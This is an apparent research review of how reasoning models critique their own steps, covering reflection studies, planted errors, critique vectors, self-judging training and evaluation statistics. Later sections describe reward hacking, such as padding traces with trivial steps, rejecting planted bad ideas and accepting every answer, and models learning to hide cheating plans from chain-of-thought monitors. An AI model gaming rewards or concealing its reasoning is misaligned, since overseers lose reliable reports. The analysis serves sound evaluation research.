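However, the 2% is a share of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right. Magistral-Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on the easy MATH-500 problems. If the first is right, the later ones can only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one. The accuracies of first and final answers are more informative. They imply that reflection removed a net 7% to 19% of the errors in first answers, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%.

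Some of these repairs may change only the form of an answer, since rewriting it in a form the program recognises would count as a correction. All eight models gained at least 3.4 points on OlympiadBench, where answers can take many forms, but none gained more than 2.1 points on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number.

In the human check of the extraction, people judged about 94% of 426 extracted candidates to be valid, but they weren't asked to look for candidates the extractor had missed. If the extractor misses a wrong first candidate, a later correction looks like a correct first attempt.

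The design also ignores corrections before the first candidate. If a model writes "a third of 24 is 6, no, 8, so she keeps 16", the first candidate is 16 and the trace counts as right on the first try. *ReasoningFlow* found that where such local checks explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Defining reflection by its wording would include these corrections. The classification prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if it explicitly comments on the model's own reasoning, wherever it occurs. But that definition would miss cases where a model solves the problem a second time without saying that it is doing so.

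Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on reasoning traces cut off after the first to the sixth candidate, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on more traces with successful corrections didn't help. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, whether such traces made up none of the training data or all of it.

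### Eliciting a better reflection

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning steps into 17 types, four of them forms of reflection. Models mostly just checked their work and rarely identified the cause of an error or changed strategy because of it. After answering, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

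The team then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to prompt a fuller reflection, including what caused the error and what to do differently. This corrected 43 of the 62, or 69%.

That is a high CS, but the experiment doesn't measure CL because every case began with a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 87% of the AIME problems in the study. At that accuracy, the gain would disappear if the same prompt made the model abandon about one right answer in ten. The experiment also had no group that tried again without reflecting, so some of the 43 may be due more to the second attempt than to the reflection. A follow-up by Chen and colleagues found more effective self-checking in a newer model, MiniMax-M2, so the poor results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may already be out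 of date.

### Planting an error in the trace

Natural errors are hard to study because nobody knows in advance where they will occur. Researchers can instead insert an error into a trace and let the model continue, as Tsui did. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) did this with 100 MATH-500 problems. The model had to continue from an opening that contained one subtle mistake and steps that followed consistently from it.

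*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model may respond to an error in its reasoning. After "7 × 8 = 54", when the correct final answer is 62, the model may propagate the error and answer 60, correct it openly and answer 62, or bypass it and answer 62 without comment. The final answer alone doesn't show whether the model corrected the error openly or bypassed it, and only the open correction contains a critique that a reader could find.

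Editing a model's reasoning might lower its accuracy simply because the text no longer looks like something the model wrote. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* therefore includes harmless edits, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. If a paraphrase lowers accuracy as much as a false step does, the false content isn't the cause of the drop.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning and scored the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer. In one case the reasoning concluded $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently like this 55% to 78% of the time and corrected the error openly less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B recovered openly in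 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500.

Phan and colleagues call the silent recovery a hidden critique ability, but the model might instead be ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem again. To test this, they hid the question so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from, and the silent recoveries persisted. This is fairly good evidence for a hidden critique ability, though reasoning often restates the numbers in a problem, which could be enough for the model to solve it again.

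Silent recovery was much rarer without planted errors. It occurred in at most 1.9% of the models' ordinary traces, and in 0% to 11% of those whose reasoning was wrong. Tsui's results suggested that models fix planted errors more easily than their own, so the recovery rate on planted errors is a poor estimate of CS on a model's own mistakes.

The team also looked for the ability in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in silent recoveries and called the difference a critique vector. Adding this vector while a model read ProcessBench solutions raised its error detection by about 5 points, and subtracting it lowered detection. The effect on ordinary problems was small. DeepSeek-R1's 32B version went from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, one more problem out of 30.

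Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A simple classifier reading a model's activations ranked the correct trace above the wrong one in about 95% of pairs. Yet the models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones. The team could not use the classifier's signal to repair the errors. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Phan and colleagues derived their vector from planted arithmetic slips. A model may carry a signal that something is wrong without having the knowledge needed to correct it.

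### Removing or changing a critique

Editing the critique while leaving the step unchanged tests a joint critic more directly. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54", followed by a critique that rejects it. An evaluator can sample 20 continuations from each of three versions of the trace. The results here are invented.

| Critique of "7 × 8 = 54" | Continuations that use 56 |
|---|---|
| Original: "wrong, it is 56" | 18 of 20 |
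| Deleted | 12 of 20 |
| Reversed: "correct" | 3 of 20 |

The critique raises the repair rate from 60% to 90%. Without the version in which the critique is deleted, an evaluator might credit the critique with all 18 repairs, although the model would have made most of them anyway. The reversed version shows that the model relies on the critique's content and that a false approval can significantly hurt its performance. Running the same test on correct steps, with a false rejection inserted, would measure how easily the critic can make the model abandon correct work.

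Deleting the critique only works as a test if the model can't immediately write it again. The evaluator may have to block new critiques for a step or two, or replace the deleted one with neutral text of similar length.

Existing tests are cruder because they remove critiques from whole traces. Stepwise Think-Critique solved about as many problems with its critiques switched off as with them on, but the critiques could have corrected some answers and spoiled a similar number of others. Comparing the outcomes problem by problem would show whether this happened.

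Kang and colleagues removed late reflections from Qwen3-8B's output by stopping the model when a small detector model detected a first candidate answer. This shortened the output by 30% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflections seldom changed an answer, but removing them increased errors by about a quarter. Some of that increase may come from the detector stopping the model too soon.

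Chen and colleagues tested individual steps by replacing each with an incompatible alternative and regenerating the rest of the trace. They concluded that many steps were unnecessary, because changing them often left the answer correct. But they used only ten questions, and their published averages don't separate critiques from other steps.

### Critiques that help only the reader

A critique should confirm a correct answer and leave it unchanged, so a high share of confirmations is not a fault in itself. How informative a confirmation is depends on how often the critic also confirms wrong answers.

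A critique that correctly rejects a wrong answer can be useful even if the model keeps the answer. A reader who sees that the model marked step 2 of the pen problem as wrong knows not to trust the 18 and where to look for the error. They can fix the step, ask another model or discard the answer. The model's CS would be zero, but discarding the answers it rejects could still bring a verifier gain. False flags take up the reader's time, so flag precision matters more when a person uses the critique than when only the model does, since the model can keep its answer despite the critique.

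Silent recovery has the opposite effect. The user gets the right answer of $18, but the reasoning above it still leads to $20. Someone checking the reasoning would find an error and might reject a correct answer. Nothing in the trace explains how the model got from $20 to $18.

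## Training experiments in which critique is rewarded

Most of the experiments so far test a model without training it further. A training experiment changes what the model is rewarded for and then tests it again, so it can show whether better solving leads to better critique, or the reverse. It can also show whether a score still measures the same thing after training raises it. In Stepwise Think-Critique, a reward for accurate verdicts improved the verdicts but not the solving. Other experiments had more mixed results.

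### Learning to judge and learning to solve

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes on the same maths problems. One copy earned reward only for right answers. The other answered each problem eight times, a program checked the answers, and the copy earned reward only for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The team left out problems on which every answer was wrong, and made each training batch half right answers and half wrong ones.

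| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Solving is the average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. Judging is the share of correct verdicts on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

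The copies rewarded only for judging solved about as many problems as the copies rewarded only for solving. The copies trained to judge also wrote less, and the 7B one used about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, while learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The second claim holds for the two smaller models, but training the 7B model to solve raised its judging score by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge.

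Training to solve improved the smallest model only slightly, so the judging copy needed little improvement to match the solver copy. Taking the most common of 32 answers to each MATH-500 problem, the model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. At 7B, the two copies have similar averages, but the judging copy did better on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) and much worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

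In the paper's notation, the judge reads the problem and the proposed solution but not the reasoning trace behind it. An obvious way to check such an answer is to solve the problem again and compare. If the models learned to do this, the reward for judging was partly a reward for solving, and the result provides little evidence about critics that read steps. A better test would give the judge a full trace and reward it for locating the first error.

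The team also alternated between the two kinds of training, which raised solving accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. These gains over training only to solve are just 0.9 to 2.5 points, so repeating the training could change them. Mixing both rewards into every update did worse than alternating, at 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. Xu and colleagues also alternated and saw no gain in solving, but they started from a model that had already learned from long reasoning traces.

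### Learning to judge from right answers alone

In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at judging reasoning steps. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for correct final answers and tested it on ProcessBench during training. Its balanced F1 rose on all four problem sets as it got better at solving problems. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply in the first 80 updates, faster than solving accuracy.

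Feng and colleagues take the early rise as a sign that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it masters the solutions. However, they started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and ProcessBench requires answers in a set format. Xu and colleagues' small model could not reliably produce that format. Some of the early rise may therefore come from learning the format. Counting the verdicts that could not be read at each stage would show how much.

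The team also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. The reasoning model QwQ-32B judged 83% of ProcessBench solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 72% when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model, the figures were 73% and 31%. This is weaker evidence than the training run because a problem that is hard to solve can also be hard to judge.

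Feng and colleagues then had two reasoning models write 64 solutions to each contest problem and judge their own work. The table below totals the results that the paper lists for some of the hardest problems.

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to the listed problems | 768 | 896 |
| Right solutions | 18 (2%) | 107 (12%) |
| Solutions the model accepted | 174 | 202 |
| Accepted solutions that were right | 6 (3%) | 37 (18%) |
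| Acceptance accuracy | 33% | 35% |
| Error detection rate | 78% | 79% |

Both models accepted far more wrong solutions than correct ones. Their acceptance accuracies were nearly the same, and so were their detection rates. A larger share of the solutions DeepSeek-R1 accepted were correct, mainly because it had written more correct solutions. The team instead concludes from this difference that the stronger model judges itself more reliably.

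On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its 64 solutions, and 10 of those (26%) were right. Of all 64 solutions, 19 (30%) were right, so a random pick from the full set would have been slightly more likely to be right than one from the accepted solutions. QwQ-32B accepted 55 solutions to the same problem, and 2 of those were right.

Self-scoring was more useful for choosing a final answer across whole contests. With 64 solutions per problem on AIME 2024, QwQ-32B got 27 of 30 answers right using self-scoring, compared with 26 using a majority vote. Most of these problems are easier than the ones in the table, so a weak critic has more correct solutions to choose from.

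### Checking the faults that a critic names

A reward for verdicts doesn't check the reasons behind them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem when they trained a model to grade proofs. The grader, which they call a verifier, gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Its first reward was

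score reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|.

A grader could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof 0 while describing a fault that the proof doesn't contain.

The team therefore had experts rate the grader's written analyses and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults the grader names exist and justify the score. The team multiplied the grader's reward for its score by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason receives little or no reward.

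After this training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and its ratings were also part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that earn higher ratings without being more accurate. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after training would show whether this happened.

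Shao and colleagues next turned to a model that writes proofs. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The team then rewarded the proof and the self-assessment together:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward for the self-assessment × meta-verifier's rating).

The proof score comes from the separate grader, and the score reward measures how close the model's own score comes to it. (A badly formatted output earns nothing.) These are the rewards for some possible outputs:

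| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Rating of the self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

If the model can't find a valid proof, it earns more by admitting the flaw than by claiming success. The weights also discourage writing a bad proof on purpose to criticise it accurately, since that earns a reward of only 0.24.

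However, the scheme depends on the separate grader. When the grader misses an error, the reward favours self-critique that misses it too. For example, if a proof leaves out a case and the grader still gives it 1, a model that notices the omission and scores its own proof 0 gets at most 0.76, while a model that approves the proof can get 1.00.

Human experts judged that the finished model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results came from a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The team reports that the model usually identified the real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete.

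The expert grades are good evidence that the whole system can produce correct proofs. They don't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed, because the team reports no version trained without it.

### Training on one's own verdicts

A model's own verdicts can also serve as the reward when it is trained to solve problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model can improve this way without outside labels. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who.

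The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The team labelled a solution right or wrong if at least 60% of the verdicts agreed, and discarded it otherwise. They then trained the model to make the solutions it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way on labels from the true answers. The training puzzles were small, and the test puzzles had two to eight people.

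| Model and training | Before | Own verdicts | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, second round on larger puzzles | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The 12B model reached 52.8% when it also revised its solutions in response to its own criticism. This nearly matches the 53.6% reached by the copy that was trained with true answers but without revision. Combining true answers with revision might have restored the gap.

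The 4B model's verdicts improved too. On 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, its acceptance accuracy rose from 52% to 62% and its detection rate from 58% to 82% after one round. With so few solutions, the rise in acceptance accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in detection is probably real. In this case, solving and judging improved together, even though the labels came from a critic that was initially only slightly better than chance.

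Training mostly made the 4B model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Three rounds raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues don't give the 32-attempt figure for the copies that trained on true answers, so those might show the same pattern.

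Results were weaker outside these puzzles. After training on general reasoning problems with its own verdicts, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on word problems involving tables. The team suspects that the model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions, but couldn't test this because the training problems have no automatically checkable answers.

### Raising a score without reasoning better

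In joint generation, the model writes both the steps in the trace and the verdicts on them. If developers rewarded it for step-level balanced F1, or kept whichever version scored highest, it could raise its score by changing the steps.

Suppose ten traces contain 100 correct steps and 20 wrong ones. The critic accepts 80 of the correct steps and rejects 8 of the wrong ones. The model could add 100 trivial lines, such as "Let's continue", and accept them all. It could also suggest 20 obviously bad ideas, such as "Maybe 7 × 8 is 10", and reject each of them.

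| Traces | Acceptance accuracy | Detection rate | Balanced F1 | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 53% | 29% |
| With trivial steps | 90% | 40% | 55% | 29% |
| With bad ideas | 80% | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| With both | 90% | 70% | 79% | 58% |

The critic misses the same 12 errors and wrongly rejects the same 20 correct steps in every row. Reporting those counts per problem would expose both tactics. Adding trivial steps raises acceptance accuracy but leaves false flags at two per trace, while adding bad ideas raises the detection rate but leaves missed errors at 1.2 per trace. Flag precision would not expose the added bad ideas, because rejecting them raises it too.

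Deleting a critique would also help to identify bad ideas that the model would not have used anyway. If the model continues in the same way with or without its rejection of "Maybe 7 × 8 is 10", the rejection did not prevent an error.

No experiment described here has shown models adopting either tactic in response to reward. Xu and colleagues' traces do contain trivial steps and suggestions that the model immediately doubts, but their critique reward does not directly credit these because it depends only on the verdict on the final answer.

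That kind of reward has a different weakness. A critic that accepts everything is right whenever the answer is right. If a share p of the answers is right, real judging earns more than blanket acceptance only when

p × A + (1 − p) × D > p, which is the same as p < D / (1 − A + D).

On final answers, Xu and colleagues' trained critic averaged 89.8% acceptance accuracy (A) and a 42.6% error detection rate (D). At these rates, accepting every answer earns more reward than the critic's verdicts once the model solves more than about 81% of its problems. Their model solved about 48%, and the reward did make it reject more wrong answers. If a model with the same critic were right 90% of the time, its verdicts would earn an average reward of 0.85, while accepting everything would earn 0.90.

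A critic's incentive to accept every answer could grow as the model gets better at solving problems. This would show up in the detection rate on wrong answers, which falls to zero when the critic accepts everything. Chen and colleagues prevent the problem by training on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that accepting everything earns a reward of only 0.50.

Gadetsky and colleagues saw other kinds of reward hacking in several training runs that used PRM scores as the reward. Shao and colleagues describe critiques that invent faults as a weakness of their first reward, but don't show that the reward made such critiques more common.

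### The dispute over rewarding visible reasoning

All of this assumes that developers should reward what a model writes in its trace. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. This is a recommendation, so OpenAI may not yet train all its models this way.

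Suppose a model loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat on a test. It can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning the plan, and a grader that sees only the reasoning can't tell which it did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

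The same thing could happen to ordinary mistakes. If a model loses reward for writing "7 × 8 = 54", even when it corrects the line straight away, it may learn to write only "7 × 8 = 56". The trace then contains fewer errors, but a reader can't tell whether the model has stopped making the mistake or stopped showing it. Planting errors in the model's reasoning before and after training would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model corrected the planted errors openly before training but silently afterwards, that would suggest the reward had taught it to hide its corrections.

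The case for process rewards is that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, as ProcessBench and the DeepMind experiment showed. Rewarding the final answer then reinforces the errors along with the sound steps. Many proofs also have no final answer to check.

These positions conflict less if developers treat the model's reasoning separately from its final response. DeepSeekMath-V2 can reason at length before it responds, and its graders assess the proof and self-assessment in the final response. Developers could therefore grade a proof strictly while leaving the reasoning ungraded. This may not fully protect the reasoning from the effects of grading, since the same model writes both and habits learned in one could carry over to the other.

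Joint generation makes this separation harder because the critiques are part of the reasoning. A PRM that rewards each step has to read that reasoning, which the guideline advises against. Xu and colleagues' main rewards are less intrusive because no grader assesses the intermediate steps. However, they still affect the whole trace and could change how openly the model reasons.

Developers can also use step scores to evaluate a model without using them as rewards. This avoids directly training the model to write reasoning traces that score well, but it also gives up any improvement in reasoning that process rewards would bring.

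To test whether rewarding a model's reasoning steps makes its reasoning less informative, researchers could train two copies of the model, rewarding only one for its steps, and then give both tasks on which they could cheat. If a monitor reading the traces catches a smaller share of the cheating by the copy with step rewards, those rewards have made its reasoning less informative. OpenAI reports that it already evaluates how well monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment.

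## Choosing measures for a model that critiques its own steps

An evaluation of joint generation should report how often the model solves the problem, how accurate its critiques are, and how much the critiques change the answers. Averaging such measures into one score, as a leaderboard might do with solving accuracy and step-level balanced F1, can rank the worse model first.

| | Model A | Model B |
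|---|---|---|
| Solves with critiques on | 70% | 68% |
| Solves with critiques off | 64% | 70% |
| Acceptance accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| Error detection rate | 45% | 75% |
| Balanced F1 | 61% | 75% |
| Combined score | 65.5 | 71.5 |

B scores six points higher than A, but A gives more correct answers, and A's critiques raise its accuracy by 6 points, while B's critiques lower B's accuracy by 2. If 100 of every 1,000 steps are wrong, B catches 75 of them and A catches only 45, but B also rejects 225 correct steps, compared with 45 for A. B is the better choice only for someone who cares far more about missed errors than about false alarms.

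Reporting the three results separately takes more computation, because the model has to attempt every problem both with and without critiques. Where possible, evaluators should also count repaired and spoiled answers separately (the CS and CL of the review experiments), since critique can repair and spoil many answers and still have a net effect of zero.

### Two sets of traces

Only the model's own traces can show whether it approves its own mistakes, but each model's traces contain different errors.

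The second set should therefore be a fixed collection of labelled traces that every compared model judges, so that no critic has easier mistakes to find than another. Lu and colleagues used this design for whole answers, with every verifier judging the same group of solvers.

Xu and colleagues had each version of their model judge only its own traces. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned version judged about 52,900 steps and the fully trained one about 60,400. Having each version also judge the other's traces would show how much of the rise in detection came from a better critic.

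The common set should contain natural errors and use human labels. It should either exclude traces from the compared models or include an equal share from each and report results on those shares separately. Otherwise one critic may judge more of its own work than another.

Labelling takes the most effort. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates how many items a given precision requires. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs about 245 wrong steps. If a tenth of all steps are wrong, finding that many means labelling about 2,450 steps, which takes about 41 hours at a minute each. The number needed in practice is higher because steps from the same problem resemble one another. The labelled set also becomes less useful over time because newer models make different mistakes.

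### Rules to fix in advance

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should write down the rules for where a step ends and how to label a withdrawn step. In the "7 × 8 = 54" example, the same four verdicts scored a balanced F1 of 100% under one labelling rule and 50% under another, so an evaluator who picks the rule afterwards can influence which model scores best.

For joint generation, a workable rule is to treat everything the model writes between two critiques as one step. A false step stays wrong even if the model later withdraws it, the correction counts as a correct step, and a step that relies on an uncorrected error is wrong. The evaluator should count steps that rely on earlier errors separately from new errors, because one uncorrected error can produce several of them. Some steps will still be hard to label, such as those that contain both a claim and a doubt about it in the same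 line. Trying the rules on a few dozen traces first will reveal most of these cases, but those traces then can't be part of the test.

### Publishing the counts

All four counts should be public: correct steps accepted and rejected, and wrong steps accepted and rejected. Anglin points out that an F1 score alone can hide which kind of error a classifier makes. With the counts, a reader can also work out flag precision for any error base rate e, using acceptance accuracy A and detection rate D:

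flag precision = D·e / (D·e + (1 − A)(1 − e)).

The lenient critic from the first section has an A of 90% and a D of 60%. When 10% of steps are wrong, 40% of its flags are right. For a stronger solver that gets 2% of steps wrong, that share falls to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098), or 11%. This assumes that A and D stay the same, which may not hold if the remaining errors are subtler.

Evaluators should also report the counts for each problem. This adds only one row per problem, makes padding with trivial steps easier to spot, and gives readers the data they need to calculate a sound margin of error.

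### Outputs without a verdict

Excluding outputs that lack a readable verdict can make a model look much better than it is. Xu and colleagues' trained model ended only 125 of its 240 AIME attempts with a readable verdict. The published solving accuracy implies 67 correct answers, all among those 125, so the other 115 attempts all failed.

| Treatment of the 115 attempts | Solving accuracy | Detection rate on final answers |
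|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67 of 125 (54%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| Count them as wrong and not rejected | 67 of 240 (28%) | 35 of 173 (20%) |
| Count them as wrong and rejected | 67 of 240 (28%) | 150 of 173 (87%) |

Xu and colleagues measured solving over all 240 attempts but critique over only the readable ones. They report the share of outputs that were readable and warn that it affects comparisons between versions.

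Neither 20% nor 87% is the only correct detection rate. An attempt that stops mid-sentence is less bad than a wrong answer marked "correct" because it doesn't mislead anyone, but the critic still hasn't detected anything. It is best to report unfinished attempts separately and to score missing verdicts the way the finished system would treat them. If the system discards any answer without an approval, a missing verdict counts as a rejection.

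Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a marked final answer, while *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) counts unreadable answers as incorrect. Counting them as incorrect penalises long-winded models, so it helps to run the test at two length limits.

### Sixty thousand steps from thirty problems

Xu and colleagues' 60,370 labelled AIME steps come from only 30 problems. If the critic doesn't understand one of those problems, it may misjudge hundreds of steps for the same reason, so the steps are not independent evidence.

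Here is a small example with six problems, each with 40 wrong steps.

| Problem | Wrong steps caught | Detection rate | Caught minus expected (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 90% | +12 |
| 2 | 34 | 85% | +10 |
| 3 | 30 | 75% | +6 |
| 4 | 18 | 45% | −6 |
| 5 | 14 | 35% | −10 |
| 6 | 12 | 30% | −12 |

The critic caught 144 of 240 errors, or 60%. If the 240 steps are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 240), or 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 66%.

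A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each problem before squaring them. With G problems,

SE = √( G/(G − 1) × Σ (caught − D × wrong)² ) / total wrong steps.

The squared deviations in the last column sum to 560, so the standard error is √(6/5 × 560) / 240, or 10.8 points. With only six problems, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 32% to 88%.

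Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors for language model tests. On real data, these were up to three times as large as ordinary standard errors. The alternative is to resample by problem, which means drawing six problems at random with replacement, keeping all the steps of each one, recalculating the detection rate, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The *evalci* (2026) software library does this.

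The information lost when items from the same problem are alike is often expressed as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per problem and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent items they are equivalent to. The AIME traces have 11,553 wrong steps, or about 385 per problem. Xu and colleagues don't publish counts by problem, so ρ is unknown, but even a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of about 39. The effective number of wrong steps would then be about 293, and the margin of error on the 61.3% detection rate would be about 6 points instead of 0.9. Adding more attempts at the same 30 problems would hardly reduce that margin, because the effective number can't exceed 30/ρ, which is 300 when ρ is 0.1.

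For final answers, the published figures allow an actual estimate. When Xu and colleagues repeated their AIME evaluation 16 times, solving accuracy averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. That spread covers luck in answering the same 30 problems, but not luck in which problems the contest contained. A single right-or-wrong answer with a 27.7% success rate has a variance of 0.200. The repeated runs imply that about 0.096 of this is luck within a problem, which leaves 0.104 for differences between problems. The standard error for problems of this kind is then

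√(0.104/30 + 0.096/240) = 6.2 points,

three times the published spread. The 2.0 is the right figure only for someone interested in these particular 30 problems.

Clustered methods also become unreliable with few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which produces variants of grade-school problems by changing the details in a template. Scores on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling by template raised this coverage to 85%, and widening the ordinary intervals using a design effect estimated from earlier data brought it close to 95%.

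*GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters. With fewer, Anglin's simulations support an interval that uses both the effective sample size and a larger multiplier, as in the six-problem example. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) instead recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

The remedy that takes the least work is to label steps from more problems, with fewer attempts at each. Xu and colleagues judged eight attempts at each of the first 30 problems of MATH-500. Judging one attempt at each of 240 problems would have needed about as many labels but given much more information.

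To compare models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each problem and calculating the standard error of those differences. This removes much of the variation caused by some problems being harder for every model. Even so, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that five or six of the nine gaps between neighbouring top-ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, remained unresolved after allowing for clusters.

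These intervals leave out two other sources of error. They don't capture random variation between training runs, because Xu and colleagues trained each version once. They also don't account for mistakes in judge labels, which researchers routinely ignore when comparing models, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

### Baselines

A self-critic should beat a critic that accepts everything, and it should also beat cheaper sources of the same information.

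The measure that takes the least computation is the model's own token likelihoods, the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether self-verification adds anything to them. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A program calculated how likely each option was under each model and took the most likely one as the model's answer, so the models didn't write anything.

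Of the two baselines, LL-AVG bases its confidence on an option's average log-probability per token, and LL-SUM uses the total. Self-verification asks the model whether the answer chosen by LL-AVG is correct, and takes the probability of "True" over "False" as the confidence. The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

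| Model and test | LL-AVG | LL-SUM | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

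Self-verification worked well for Qwen-7B on science questions. On TruthfulQA, it beat LL-AVG but lost to LL-SUM, so a comparison with LL-AVG alone would have favored self-verification. TinyLlama's confidence was higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

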